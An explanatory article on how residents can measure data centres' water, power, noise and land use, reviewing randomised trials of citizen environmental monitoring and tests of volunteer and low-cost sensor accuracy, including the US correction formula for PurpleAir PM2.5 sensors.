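# Community-led monitoring of data centres' water, power and land use

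## What data centres take from a place, and who measures it

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In January 2026 the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation in Washington, put the US total at just over 3,900, including sites still in planning or under construction, or nearly 37% of the world's total. Community-led monitoring is repeated measurement in which the people affected decide what to measure and control the results, with or without professional help. Around data centres it uses loggers in wells, air sensors, sound meters, public records, drones and satellite data. Judging these readings takes some knowledge of what a site uses and gives off, and of who already measures it.

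### Cooling and water

Almost all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing therefore has to shed about as much heat as 100,000 one-kilowatt electric heaters running day and night. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study of American data centres and public water systems, divide this cooling into two stages. In the first, air or a closed loop of liquid carries heat from the chips to a heat exchanger inside the building. This stage consumes no water, because the liquid is reused. The second stage moves the heat outdoors. A cooling tower does this by evaporating water, while a dry cooler blows air over sealed pipes, much as a car radiator does. Many newer sites run dry coolers for most of the year and evaporate water only on hot days.

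A developer who promises a "closed-loop" system may mean only the first stage of cooling. One campus under construction in Indiana has a closed loop but has also secured 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

Operators want water for cooling because it saves electricity. According to company disclosures collected by Han and colleagues, water-cooled sites use 25 to 35% less electricity than air-cooled ones, and the saving comes in summer, when grids are under most strain. A town that refuses to supply the water may get a heavier load on its power lines instead.

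Withdrawal is all the water a site takes, and consumption is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return. Data centres consume 70 to 90% of the water they withdraw, compared with 5 to 15% for homes. Data centres send the rest to the sewer, mostly as "blowdown", the salty water that operators drain from cooling towers as evaporation concentrates the minerals in it.

Data centres' water use looks modest in national totals. *Water & Data Centers*, a white paper from the Water Foundation, an American philanthropy, puts their direct consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. Power stations evaporate far more water generating electricity for them, some 211 billion gallons in 2023 by one estimate the paper cites, but usually away from the data centres and seldom from the drinking supply. Han and colleagues project that even in 2030 data centres will account for only about 1% of the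 water that American public systems withdraw.

### The hottest day

Engineers size treatment plants, pumps and mains for the day of highest use, so a new customer affects a water system mainly through its peak-day demand. The usual measure is the peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average daily use. It runs from 1.5 to 2.5 for a system's other customers taken together, and Han and colleagues estimate that it is 3 to 10 for data centres.

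Much of the evidence on how far data centres' peak daily water use exceeds their average is inferred, since few operators disclose daily figures. In Iowa, a water works publishes the monthly use of its twenty largest customers, including a data centre whose peak month between 2022 and 2025 was 4.3 times its average month. Multiplying by 1.5, a standard allowance for the worst day within a month, gives a peak day at least 6.45 times the average. The highest ratio, above 30, comes from planning documents for a Wisconsin site, which requested 0.7 million gallons a day against an expected average of about 23,000. In Virginia, data centres served by Prince William Water had a measured ratio of 10 in 2024. The ratio falls to about 3.6 across Northern Virginia, where the figure combines many sites with different cooling systems.

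A site with 100 MW of computing and evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day reserved for it. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) last surveyed American water systems, in 2006, the average system serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had 0.84 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. Han and colleagues argue that these systems are unlikely to have much more today, because utilities add capacity only in step with population. In Newton County, Georgia, a single project asked for about 6 million gallons a day, which the county could not supply.

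*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) measures the water a site evaporates on its peak day as a share of the most its host utility can deliver in a day. Across ten American sites, this index ranged from 0.2% to 134%.

### Two ratios and what they leave out

Operators usually report efficiency. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use, so at a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computing load. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of computing electricity. Han and colleagues found WUEs from 0.06 to 1.36 among twelve large operators in 2024.

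A data centre whose computers draw a constant 100 MW uses 2.4 million kWh a day for computing (100,000 kW × 24 hours). At a WUE of 1 litre per kWh, it uses 2.4 million litres of water a day, about 634,000 US gallons.

Those 2.4 million litres could be withdrawal or consumption, depending on whose definition of WUE is used. Han and colleagues treat WUE as consumption. If three-quarters of the water delivered evaporates, which is typical, the utility has to deliver 3.2 million litres. According to *Estimating data center water use* (2026), however, the Green Grid, the industry body that proposed the ratio, included blowdown in 2011, which makes WUE closer to a measure of withdrawal. Under that definition, the utility delivers 2.4 million litres and about 1.8 million evaporate.

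The season matters more. Han and colleagues used government records to calculate a planned peak-day WUE of 1.15 for a campus in Leesburg, Virginia. The same operator's sites across Northern Virginia averaged 0.14 over a year. At those rates, the 100 MW example would use 336,000 litres on an average day and 2.76 million on the hottest. Its annual WUE is about a seventh of the first site's WUE of 1, but on its hottest day it uses more water than the first site does on an average day.

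Evaporative cooling lowers a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) but raises its water usage effectiveness (WUE), and dry coolers do the reverse. An operator can therefore improve its PUE by using more water, or its WUE by using more electricity. Weather also affects both numbers. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026), a critique of European Union rules on data centres, points out that China sets different PUE targets for its warmer and cooler regions.

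Both ratios also divide by the energy the computing equipment uses, so an operator who doubles the number of servers can double the water and power a site takes and still report the same PUE and WUE. Neither ratio accounts for local conditions. Sultana and Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond PUE*, give the example of two sites with a PUE of 1.1, one drawing on a depleted aquifer and the other recycling wastewater. The effect of a withdrawal also depends on the river it comes from. Akinade and colleagues report that withdrawing 14 million litres a day would take 0.05% of the water that can be spared from the Missouri River in a drought, and 104% of what can be spared from the Salt River in Arizona.

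### Power, air, noise, land and heat

A single modern AI data centre can use as much power as 100,000 homes, according to WRI. The source of that power determines where the pollution falls. If the site draws its power from the grid, the emissions come from whichever power stations raise their output to meet the extra load. In the United States, these stations usually burn gas and sometimes coal, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). They may be far away, and an air sensor at the data centre's fence will not detect their emissions.

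Operators also keep diesel generators on site for outages and run them in tests, and some have installed gas turbines for everyday supply, as at Southaven, Mississippi. The uncontrolled emission factors that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid tabulate imply that diesel emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxides (gases that irritate the lungs and help form ozone) per unit of electricity as gas. WRI's figure is 200 to 600 times, compared with gas power plants, so the ratio evidently depends on the gas plant chosen. However, backup generators run for few hours, while a turbine may run all year.

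Cooling fans make a steady hum, and generator tests add louder bursts. Reported levels in nearby neighbourhoods range from 40 to 59 decibels on the A-weighted scale, which is adjusted to human hearing. The EPA's long-standing guideline for outdoor annoyance is 55 decibels, but that is a day-night average, which counts night-time sound more heavily, and few measurements near data centres use it.

Land use is the easiest of these effects to see. The average site covered 224 acres in 2024, 144% more than in 2022, according to WRI, and the largest campuses exceed 1,000 acres. Heat is the least documented. All of a site's waste heat goes into the local air or water, but Akinade and colleagues list its effect on neighbours only as a possibility.

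### Who has the readings

A data centre's operator has, or could collect, nearly all the measurements of its water, power and land use. But Sultana and Ahmed cite a 2024 industry survey in which only 41% of operators tracked their water use. Most operators that publish figures give one annual total, often for the whole company.

Municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water, according to the Water Foundation, so water utilities also meter how much the sites use. They read the meters for billing and seldom publish the results, though the Iowa water works is an exception. Even the capacity a utility has reserved for a site is often confidential for commercial reasons. Power utilities, too, meter data centres' electricity use and generally keep individual customers' readings private.

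Permitting agencies are the most open of the four, since air permits, discharge permits and violations are generally public record. But a permit sets a limit, and a site may stay well below it. Operators also tend to reserve more water than they expect to use, in case of extreme heat or later growth. Neighbours can therefore often find out the most a site may take, and sometimes its yearly total, but rarely how much it took on a given day. Sultana and Ahmed tried to audit three Illinois sites from public records and found them insufficient.

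Some of the gap is deliberate. WRI cites a review that found 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. Kassir (2026) argues in *A Question of Fit*, a report from the California Institute of Technology, that these agreements, opaque ownership and hurried approvals can together hide a project's basic features until officials have made the main decisions.

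Opposition to data centres has grown quickly. The *Q1 2026* report from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion that were blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. It counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae, a climate-services company, counts only projects that opponents stopped outright. It found 16 in the third quarter, with an estimated $64 billion of investment, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four and developers withdrew five, according to McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, reported that voters had decided 47 local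 ballot measures on data centres by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. The effect on construction is comparatively small. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed more than 300 local moratoria project by project and expected delays to about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in those areas, excluding a pause by the Texas environmental regulator. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compared that with the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027.

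### Degrees of participation

Some residents have responded by taking their own measurements, and others have joined schemes that somebody else runs. Both are forms of participatory monitoring. Degrees of participation are usually pictured as a ladder, like the one the planner Sherry Arnstein drew for citizen participation in 1969, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top.

Monitoring schemes give residents different levels of control. At the lowest level, the operator chooses the instruments and the questions, and invites residents to watch the sampling or sit on a panel that hears the results. At the next level, scientists or an agency design the study and residents collect the readings. At the third, residents and professionals choose the questions together and both hold the data. Only the highest level is community-led monitoring in the strict sense, because residents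 decide what to measure, choose their own experts and publish when they like.

The rung determines who can withhold an unfavourable reading, but a higher rung does not mean better data. A company may own excellent instruments, and a residents' group may keep a careless log. Community control can also make official recognition harder to get, because an agency relying on the data will often want to use its own methods, and sometimes its own staff.

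### Four tests of credible data

Whoever takes the readings, four tests determine how much weight they can bear.

The first is accuracy, meaning how close a reading comes to the true value and whether anyone knows the size of the error. A cheap air sensor that always reads 20% high is still useful once its owner knows this. The owner can find the error by collocation, which means running the sensor beside a reference monitor, an instrument that meets the regulator's standard.

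A reading can be compared with another figure, such as a legal limit or a reading from an earlier year or another town, only if both use the same quantity, the same averaging period and a similar method. For the noise levels above, a short porch reading of 52 decibels cannot be checked directly against a day-night average of 55. Comparisons over time also need baseline measurements from before the site was built or switched on, which cannot be collected afterwards.

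Attribution means showing that the data centre, and nothing else, caused a change. This is hard to do for water. In hot climates, as Akinade and colleagues point out, cooling demand peaks in the same weeks that streams run low and everyone else uses the most water, so a well that drops in July has several possible causes. It helps to have a control site, which is a similar well or street outside the area the data centre is thought to affect, measured by the group in the same way at the same time. Timing also helps if a pollutant or noise rises when the generators start and falls when they stop.

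The last test is whether officials or courts accept the data, and much of that depends on paperwork. Agencies look for a quality assurance plan, a written procedure for siting, calibration, record-keeping and data checks that the group agreed on before it started. Some findings count only if they come from a reference monitor, however good the other data may be. The evidence required also depends on its use. A month of sensor readings may be enough to prompt an inspection with better equipment, but far from enough to support a fine.

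## Randomised trials: does monitoring by citizens reduce pollution and overuse?

Comparing places that monitor with places that do not cannot show whether monitoring reduces pollution or overuse, because the places differ in other ways. A village that organises its own water patrol probably has trusted leaders and neighbours who already care about the wells, and these might have protected the wells without a patrol. By contrast, people often start measuring because pollution is getting worse, which would make monitoring look harmful in a simple comparison.

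In a randomised trial, researchers list places that could take part, assign monitoring to some at random and use the rest as controls. With enough places, the two groups start out roughly alike, even in things nobody recorded, so any later difference between them comes from monitoring or chance. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, researchers usually calculate a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. If that range includes zero, chance alone could explain the result.

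### Shared forests and wells in six countries

The largest set of trials ran in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues assigned monitoring to 400 communities and collected the same data in 347 control communities, as they report in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*. A common pool resource, such as a forest or an aquifer, is one that many people use and that is hard to fence off. Britain's Department for International Development paid $150,000 to $250,000 for each trial, according to *Round III*, a page from EGAP, the research network that coordinated the trials.

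In every country except China, local organisations opened the programme with community workshops. Trained monitors then received small payments to report on the resource monthly or quarterly for at least a year. Residents saw the findings on fliers or at meetings, and so did at least one body that managed the resource. Purohit, in a policy brief with the same title as the paper, lists the designs:

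| Country | Resource | Main threat | Monitored communities | Controls | Measure of use or damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Urban waterways | Pollution by industry and individuals | 80 | 80 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
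| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 | Deforestation |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

Across the six countries, monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised residents' knowledge and satisfaction. Slough and colleagues call these effects modest. The gains were largest where overuse was worst. Residents' willingness to protect the resource themselves rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, so it did not change overall.

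These schemes were participatory but not strictly community-led, because researchers and their partners chose the resource, the instruments and the reporting schedule.

The two groundwater trials are the most relevant to people worried about their wells. In Costa Rica, the monitored communities pumped less and had better water after a year, but the estimates were imprecise. According to WUR, the Dutch university where one of the researchers works, the programme was still at least as cost-effective as another in the same region that encouraged households to install water-saving devices. In Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil, few of the 80 communities took up monitoring, and activity declined over the year. Purohit attributes this to the local partners' weaker presence on the ground and to water-level sensors that did not suit every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring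 in rural Brazil* adds that uptake was lower where leaders or neighbours found it hard to coordinate. In the other five countries, at least 80% of the communities monitored in every quarter.

### Satellite alerts in the Peruvian Amazon

Peru's trial is closer to a data centre dispute, because outsiders did most of the damage. Loggers, settlers and coca growers cleared the forest, often under private deals with individual residents. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, worked with indigenous federations, whose leaders helped select 76 communities and watched the random draw that assigned 39 of them to the programme. Each of the 36 that took part chose three monitors, who received monthly satellite alerts, used a smartphone map to find the flagged sites and were paid for one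 patrol a month. The community then decided whether to confront the intruders or call in the state.

Satellites also measured the outcome, the area of tree cover lost. In the first year, communities with the programme lost an average of 8.4 hectares (52%) less than the controls, with a confidence interval from 19.4 hectares less to 2.6 hectares more. In the second year the difference shrank to 3.3 hectares, with an interval from 13.6 less to 7.0 more. Rainforest Foundation US, which designed and ran the programme, announced drops of 52% and 21%, but chance could explain either. The evidence for a real effect is stronger when the Peruvian data are pooled with those of the other five countries, where the probability of so large a result by chance alone is below 0.5%.

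Most of the saving came from the half of the sample that had been losing the most forest. The estimated first-year saving there was 22 hectares, though the interval again just included zero. The other half had little forest loss to prevent. The effect may have been weaker in the second year because a state campaign against coca seems to have reduced clearing in the worst-hit control communities, which narrowed the gap between control and monitored communities.

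Monitors became better at finding damage. Their monthly reports doubled over the first year, although they walked no further. But their neighbours became less willing to pay for community patrols and relied less on patrols and assemblies for information. The share of residents who named the monitors as the authority over the forest was 22.5 percentage points higher than in control communities. Slough and colleagues think paid monitoring replaced voluntary patrols that too few people joined, though they could not link this change to the reduction in tree loss. The same shift might weaken a residents' group that relies on turnout at public hearings, if neighbours left the issue to the people with the instruments.

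Two of the 39 communities lay so close to illegal activity that staff could not safely reach them, and a third, which depended largely on timber for its income, did not want the programme. The researchers still counted all three as monitored, because leaving out the hardest places would have undermined the fair comparison that random assignment created.

*Cooperation in the Commons* describes a randomised evaluation of a four-year programme in Namibia that helped herding communities to manage their pasture and cattle jointly. Eight of thirteen measures of social life and behaviour improved, and the gains were large and lasting. The programme had no effect or a negative effect on the land, the cattle and household finances, perhaps because the communities could not keep out herds whose owners had not joined.

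### Reports to officials in Jiangsu

The Chinese arm of the six-country project tested two ways measurement could lead to cleaner water. Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt (2021), in *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action*, studied 160 small urban waterways in the industrial province of Jiangsu. The government had already listed all of them for clean-up under a national programme for "black and smelly" rivers. At the start, 91% failed the official standard.

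A local environmental organisation trained about three volunteers for each of 80 waterways. Twice a month for 15 months, they noted the water's clarity and smell and used cheap kits to test it for acidity, oxygen and common pollutants. The researchers and the organisation turned the results into quarterly scores and rankings. Scores for 20 randomly chosen waterways went only to county, city and provincial officials, scores for another random 20 appeared only on posters near the water, and scores for the other 40 were shared both ways. Two accredited laboratories sampled all 160 waterways before and after, so the trial's result does not depend on the accuracy of the volunteers' kits.

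Reports to officials cut pollution by 19% on average, with an interval from 1% to 37%. The posters had no detectable effect on the water, littering or residents' complaints, and few people seem to have read them. About 11% of people living near the posters said they learned about local water from community notices, compared with 12% near unmonitored waterways. People scanned the code on the posters an average of nine times per waterway over the whole study. The researchers dropped dissolved oxygen from the pollution index, contrary to their registered plan, because the laboratory readings contained anomalies. Pollution also fell under other definitions of the index.

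Volunteers tested the water at all 80 sites and the posters had no effect, which suggests that testing achieved little until the results reached officials. Residents littered as much as before, so the improvement probably came from public works such as sewers and dredging. The researchers sent the same rankings to three levels of government so that each local office would know its superiors had seen them, but they could not directly observe whether this made local offices act. In interviews covering 82 of the waterways, 40% of the responsible officials reported pressure from above to respond to citizens' complaints.

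The programme cost $103,500, or about $1,300 per monitored waterway. The volunteers were unpaid, and 78% of them stayed for the full 15 months.

### Public and private appeals against polluting firms

In the other Chinese trial, citizens took no measurements because the state already collected the data. China's environment ministry automatically collects hourly emissions readings from 24,620 large plants, which produce more than 75% of the country's industrial emissions. Provincial websites publish the readings in real time, so residents can see a breach as soon as the regulator can. Even so, more than a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) used these readings to study what happens when citizens complain.

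The researchers randomly assigned every plant to a control group or one of several treatment groups. For eight months they checked the published readings each day for plants over the limit. When a treated plant exceeded it, a volunteer complained by the route assigned to that plant. Some volunteers complained privately, by calling the government hotline or sending a message to the regulator or the firm. Others posted a complaint to the regulator on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, where every city's environment bureau has an official account. The private and public complaints used essentially the same wording. The volunteers acted on nearly 3,000 violations.

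Public appeals cut violations by more than 60% compared with the control group. They lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2% and average chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in waste water, by 3.7%. The averages fell much less than violations did because they include the many plants that seldom broke a limit. Most of the improvement came from habitual offenders, particularly those that had gone far over the limit. Private appeals brought only modest gains.

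To find out why publicity mattered, the researchers added ten "likes" and "shares" to some of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have attracted fewer than one on average. This raised the chance of a reply from the regulator by 40% and the chance of an on-site inspection by nearly 65%, and it doubled the length of written replies. They looked for other explanations and found no evidence that the appeals had prompted other citizens to complain or led firms to falsify their readings. The 2024 *American Economic Review* version of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* attributes the effect to a shift in regulators' priorities from economic growth towards avoiding public unrest over pollution.

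Appeals about one plant might draw inspectors away from others, which could then pollute more. To test this, the researchers treated 95% of the plants in some cities and 70% in others. Plants that received no appeals did not pollute more where appeals were more common. Sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was 3.5% lower in the cities with more treated plants, though the difference is only weakly statistically significant.

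In Jiangsu, reports sent only to officials worked and public posters failed, while in the appeals trial public posts worked and private complaints did little. A likely reason is that officials responded when someone who mattered to them could see the same information. Rankings sent to the provincial government exposed a county office to scrutiny by its superiors, and a Weibo post with a few shares exposed a regulator to scrutiny by the public. A hotline call did neither, and it competed with many others. The national hotline and its website received 1.86 million complaints between 2017 and 2019. This is a reason for residents who have readings to send the same figures to several agencies at once, let each know that the others have them, and publish them where officials already look.

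### How far the results apply to a data centre

The appeals trial depended on a legal limit and a public, hourly record of who exceeded it. Neighbours of a data centre seldom have both. A site that draws no more water than it has reserved breaks no rule, even if nearby wells run low, and whether outsiders can see its daily use depends on reporting laws and the utility's practices. The closest match is a site with its own turbines or generators, because its air permit sets legal limits on emissions.

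The Chinese results also depended on a government that wanted the pollution cut. Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt warn that monitoring is unlikely to have any effect unless the authorities that make the rules have a strong interest in enforcing them. The 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement* notes that the appeals trial worked through state-sanctioned channels. A local government that has courted a data centre, and perhaps signed a non-disclosure agreement with it, may already know more about the site than the residents do. Better information would then change little, so public pressure is the more promising mechanism.

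Public pressure could be stronger where officials face voters. The Jiangsu researchers expect people outside authoritarian systems to be more willing to get involved, but their trial could not test this. Even if they are right, a few extra shares on a post might not sway a council that already faces packed hearings over a data centre.

Average effects are a poor guide to how a single powerful operator will respond. Violations could fall by 60% across thousands of plants without changing at the few whose owners have the best political connections. A dispute over one site also can't be randomised, so a group that wants to know whether its own monitoring made a difference has to rely on baselines and control sites, which give weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

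The trials also measured the behaviour of existing plants, villages and city offices. Many of the decisions that determine a data centre's effect on its neighbours, such as zoning, the water reservation and the choice of cooling system, are made before it opens. None of these trials tested whether residents' measurements can change such decisions.

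## Side-by-side tests: do community measurements match official ones?

In the Jiangsu trial, the volunteers' kits did not have to be accurate because accredited laboratories measured the outcome. Residents who want to show that a data centre has lowered the water level in a well or polluted the air usually have only their own readings, so errors in those readings matter. The standard way to find them is a side-by-side test. For air, this means running the sensor next to a reference monitor, which is called collocation. For water, a volunteer and a laboratory test parts of the same sample.

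### Bias and noise

Bias is a steady error in one direction, as with a kitchen scale that always reads 10 grams heavy. Averaging more readings doesn't reduce it, but anyone who knows its size can subtract it. Noise is random error, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* readings divides the noise by the square root of *n*. An air sensor whose hourly readings scatter by 5 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) would have daily averages that scatter by about 1, since the square root of 24 is roughly 4.9. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a damp night can push several hourly readings the same way.

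Researchers often combine bias and noise in one number, the root mean square error (RMSE). They square the gap between each reading and the reference value, average the squares and take the square root. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. Sylvester, Hauenstein and Shakya (2026) ran cheap particle sensors in the Philadelphia area beside a sampler that collects particles on a filter for weighing (*Validation of PurpleAir PM2.5 Sensors in Temperate Urban Environments*). The raw readings had an RMSE of 5.2 µg/m³ and were 4.3 µg/m³ too high on average. Their squares are about 27 and 18, so bias made up about two-thirds of the squared error.

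A high correlation shows only that two instruments' readings rise and fall together, so a sensor that always reads half the true value would still correlate perfectly with an accurate one. *Sensortoolkit*, a 2025 paper on software for testing air sensors, reports that in dusty Phoenix, Arizona, units of one model typically differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.3 µg/m³ but underestimated concentrations by almost half. Neighbours' sensors may therefore agree with each other and still all be inaccurate.

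Official instruments have errors too. In *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021) looked up how 24 continuous reference monitors compared with the filter method. Ten read more than 10% high, at least one by as much as 30%, and all ten belonged to the same product line.

### Volunteers against professionals

In *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017) gathered 63 published studies containing 1,363 comparisons between volunteers' data and reference data, usually a professional's. They set three thresholds, which they call relatively low, and applied whichever fitted the statistics a study reported. Volunteers' data were not significantly different from the reference in 62% of comparisons, agreed with it at least 80% of the time in 55%, and had a correlation of 0.5 or more in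 51%. The 62% is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem, because a test with few samples usually detects only large differences. A higher share of the studies' abstracts, 73%, described the volunteers' data favourably.

More than 60% of these comparisons concerned animals and fewer than 1% concerned air, so the review is only a rough guide to instrument readings. Agreement was lowest in freshwater studies, more than 40 percentage points below marine or land studies. Training was associated with agreement 22 points higher, and volunteers with an economic or health stake in the question scored 68 points higher than other volunteers. These estimates can't be literally right, because the same model predicts 129% agreement for some untrained marine volunteers. The model also explains only a fifth of the variation.

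The direction of the result on stakes is still relevant because opponents of a data centre can expect to be accused of collecting biased data. In these studies, people with a stake matched the professionals better. But a side-by-side test will not catch someone who reads an instrument accurately but chooses the worst hours to read it.

A newer review, *Freshwater monitoring across the globe* (Gumiero, Veronesi and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to water testing. It examined 34 studies that used volunteers' data on rivers and other fresh water, and put the accuracy at 70 to 90% of laboratory values. Thirty-one of the studies validated their data, for example by having a laboratory test the same samples. The reviewers found papers partly by following references from well-cited ones, and all 34 had volunteer data good enough to publish. Projects whose kits failed probably were not published,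 so the range likely overstates the average kit's accuracy.

Measurements that are 70 to 90% accurate are good enough to find a creek with three times the nitrate of its neighbour. They would not reveal a 10% rise after a data centre began discharging into the creek, unless most of the error was a consistent bias that the group had measured. Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues (2016) argue in *Assessing data quality in citizen science* that users should judge each data set on its design and purpose, and not mark it down simply because volunteers collected it.

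### Well levels

Depth to water is simpler to measure than chemistry. The owner lowers a marked tape into the well until an electric probe at its end touches the water. *Community-Based Groundwater Monitoring Network Using a Citizen-Science Approach* (Little, Hayashi and Liang, 2016) describes how this worked in Rocky View County, which surrounds Calgary in Alberta. In 2005 the province had one observation well in the county's 3,900 square kilometres. After a newspaper advertisement, 49 owners volunteered, and 39 of their wells passed a screening that required a driller's report, safe access and a water level that recovered quickly after pumping. Each owner received a kit costing 700 Canadian dollars.

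The tape itself adds little error. A bigger risk is misreading it, for example recording 12.51 metres instead of 11.51. The coordinator compared every new figure with the well's earlier ones and contacted the owner if it looked inconsistent. The other risk is measuring at the wrong time, because a running pump lowers the water level. Owners therefore measured with the pump off and took three readings over several minutes to check that the level had settled.

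Some wells in the network had automatic loggers, which recorded the water level every 30 minutes. The researchers removed the dips caused by pumping from these records before calculating daily averages. The important difference between owners and loggers is how often they measure. Most of the wells had a reading at least every two months, which is often enough to follow a slow decline, but an owner would almost certainly miss a two-day drop in the hottest week of July, when a data centre's demand peaks.

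*Measuring the unseen* (Prajapati, Talchabhadel and colleagues, 2021) describes a stronger check, used in a network of 45 wells in Nepal's Kathmandu Valley. Volunteers measured water levels on the 15th of each month at about 7 a.m., before anyone drew water, and photographed the tape. Staff compared every typed reading with its photographs and recorded each edit. With photographs like these on file, a data centre operator's hydrologist who doubted a reading could check it years later.

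Long records are harder to get than accurate ones. The Regional District of Nanaimo in British Columbia, which has loggers in volunteers' wells, says in *Groundwater Monitoring* that at least five to ten years of readings are needed before long-term trends begin to show. Rocky View Well Watch had 40 active wells at the end of 2011 and 24 in January 2024, according to its *Groundwater Connections* (2024).

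### Phone sound apps

Phone microphones and sound processing are designed mainly for speech and differ between models, so each combination of phone and app needs its own correction. To find it, the owner has to run the phone beside a calibrated meter at several loudness levels, preferably near the noise in question, because a phone that measures voices accurately can give a wrong reading for a low hum. An untested phone can still log when a noise starts and stops, but showing that the noise exceeds a decibel limit takes a proper meter and a standard protocol.

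### The correction for PurpleAir sensors

PM2.5 means airborne particles under 2.5 micrometres across, which reach deep into the lungs. The filter method collects them for a day and weighs them. A PurpleAir sensor, which costs less than $300, estimates the particles' mass from the laser light they scatter. The amount of light a given mass scatters depends on the particles' size, composition and wetness. The manufacturer calibrates the laser counters on air from several Chinese cities, and in most of the United States the raw readings are about 40% too high.

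Barkjohn and her co-authors, who work at the EPA, looked for one correction for the whole country. They collected data from 53 sensors that air agencies had run beside official monitors at 39 sites in 16 states between September 2017 and January 2020. They used 24-hour averages, the period the US daily standard covers. Iowa supplied more than half of the data, so they cut its share to match California's but kept all its high-pollution days.

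Each sensor contains two laser counters, so the researchers could check one against the other. They discarded a day's average if the counters differed by more than 5 µg/m³ and also by more than 61% of their mean. A day with readings of 24 and 10 µg/m³ would be discarded. A day with readings of 4 and 1.5 µg/m³ would be kept because the difference, though 91% of the mean, is only 2.5 µg/m³. This rule removed 2.1% of the data, and the researchers also dropped three sensors whose counters persistently disagreed. Spiders and insects may cause some of the mismatches.

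They then fitted a series of increasingly complicated equations. A straight line left an RMSE of 2.88 µg/m³, a humidity term brought it down to 2.52, and the most elaborate equation, with 15 coefficients, reached 2.42. To see which would work in new places, they fitted each equation to 15 states and tested it on the sixteenth. The elaborate versions did no better there than the one with humidity, which became the correction:

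**PM2.5 = 0.524 × PA − 0.0862 × RH + 5.75**

PA is the average of the two counters' raw readings in µg/m³, from PurpleAir's "cf_1" output. RH is relative humidity in per cent. In damp air, particles take up water, swell and scatter more light, so the formula subtracts more as humidity rises.

Suppose a sensor averages 50 µg/m³ over a day at 70% humidity. The formula gives 26.2 − 6.0 + 5.75, or about 26. The US daily standard is 35, so a group that published the raw figure would probably announce a breach that hadn't happened. On clean, dry days the correction raises the reading instead. At 30% humidity, a raw reading of 3 becomes 4.7.

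Across the full data set, with an average concentration of 9 µg/m³, the correction cut the RMSE from 8 to 3 µg/m³. Corrected sensors put the day in the right US Air Quality Index category 91% of the time. If a data centre added 1 µg/m³ to a street's average, the remaining error would hide the increase on any single day, and detecting it would take many days of comparison with a control site.

The Philadelphia test by Sylvester and colleagues, which used a newer sensor model, supports the formula. The formula did best among the corrections they tried, cutting the RMSE from 5.2 to 1.6 µg/m³. It already allows for the air inside a PurpleAir case being warmer and 10 to 24 percentage points drier than the air outside. When they used humidity readings from the city's airport, the corrected results averaged 1.6 µg/m³ too low, compared with 0.1 µg/m³ too high with the sensor's own readings.

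### Where the correction fails

In Fairbanks, Alaska, corrected sensors sometimes read more than 5 µg/m³ too low between November and February, when temperatures ran from −1 to −25°C. The manufacturer rates the sensors' particle counters only down to −10°C. Cold cannot fully explain this error, because nearly all the sub-freezing readings from other states were free of it. Some property of the particles in Fairbanks may also contribute.

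Damp air is a problem for the correction because the data behind it included few days above 80% humidity and few sites in the south-east. *Calibration of PurpleAir low-cost particulate matter sensors* describes a model built for that region that cut the error by a further 16 to 23%. The humidity term can also cause problems in dry places. *Characterizing Particulate Matter Impacts of Smoke From 2022 to 2023 Agricultural Burning* reports a 14-day test in Colorado in which the correction reduced the average gap with the reference monitor from 3.6 to 2.0 µg/m³ but lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.64. Multiplying readings by a positive constant or adding a constant does not change a correlation, so the humidity term probably added scatter.

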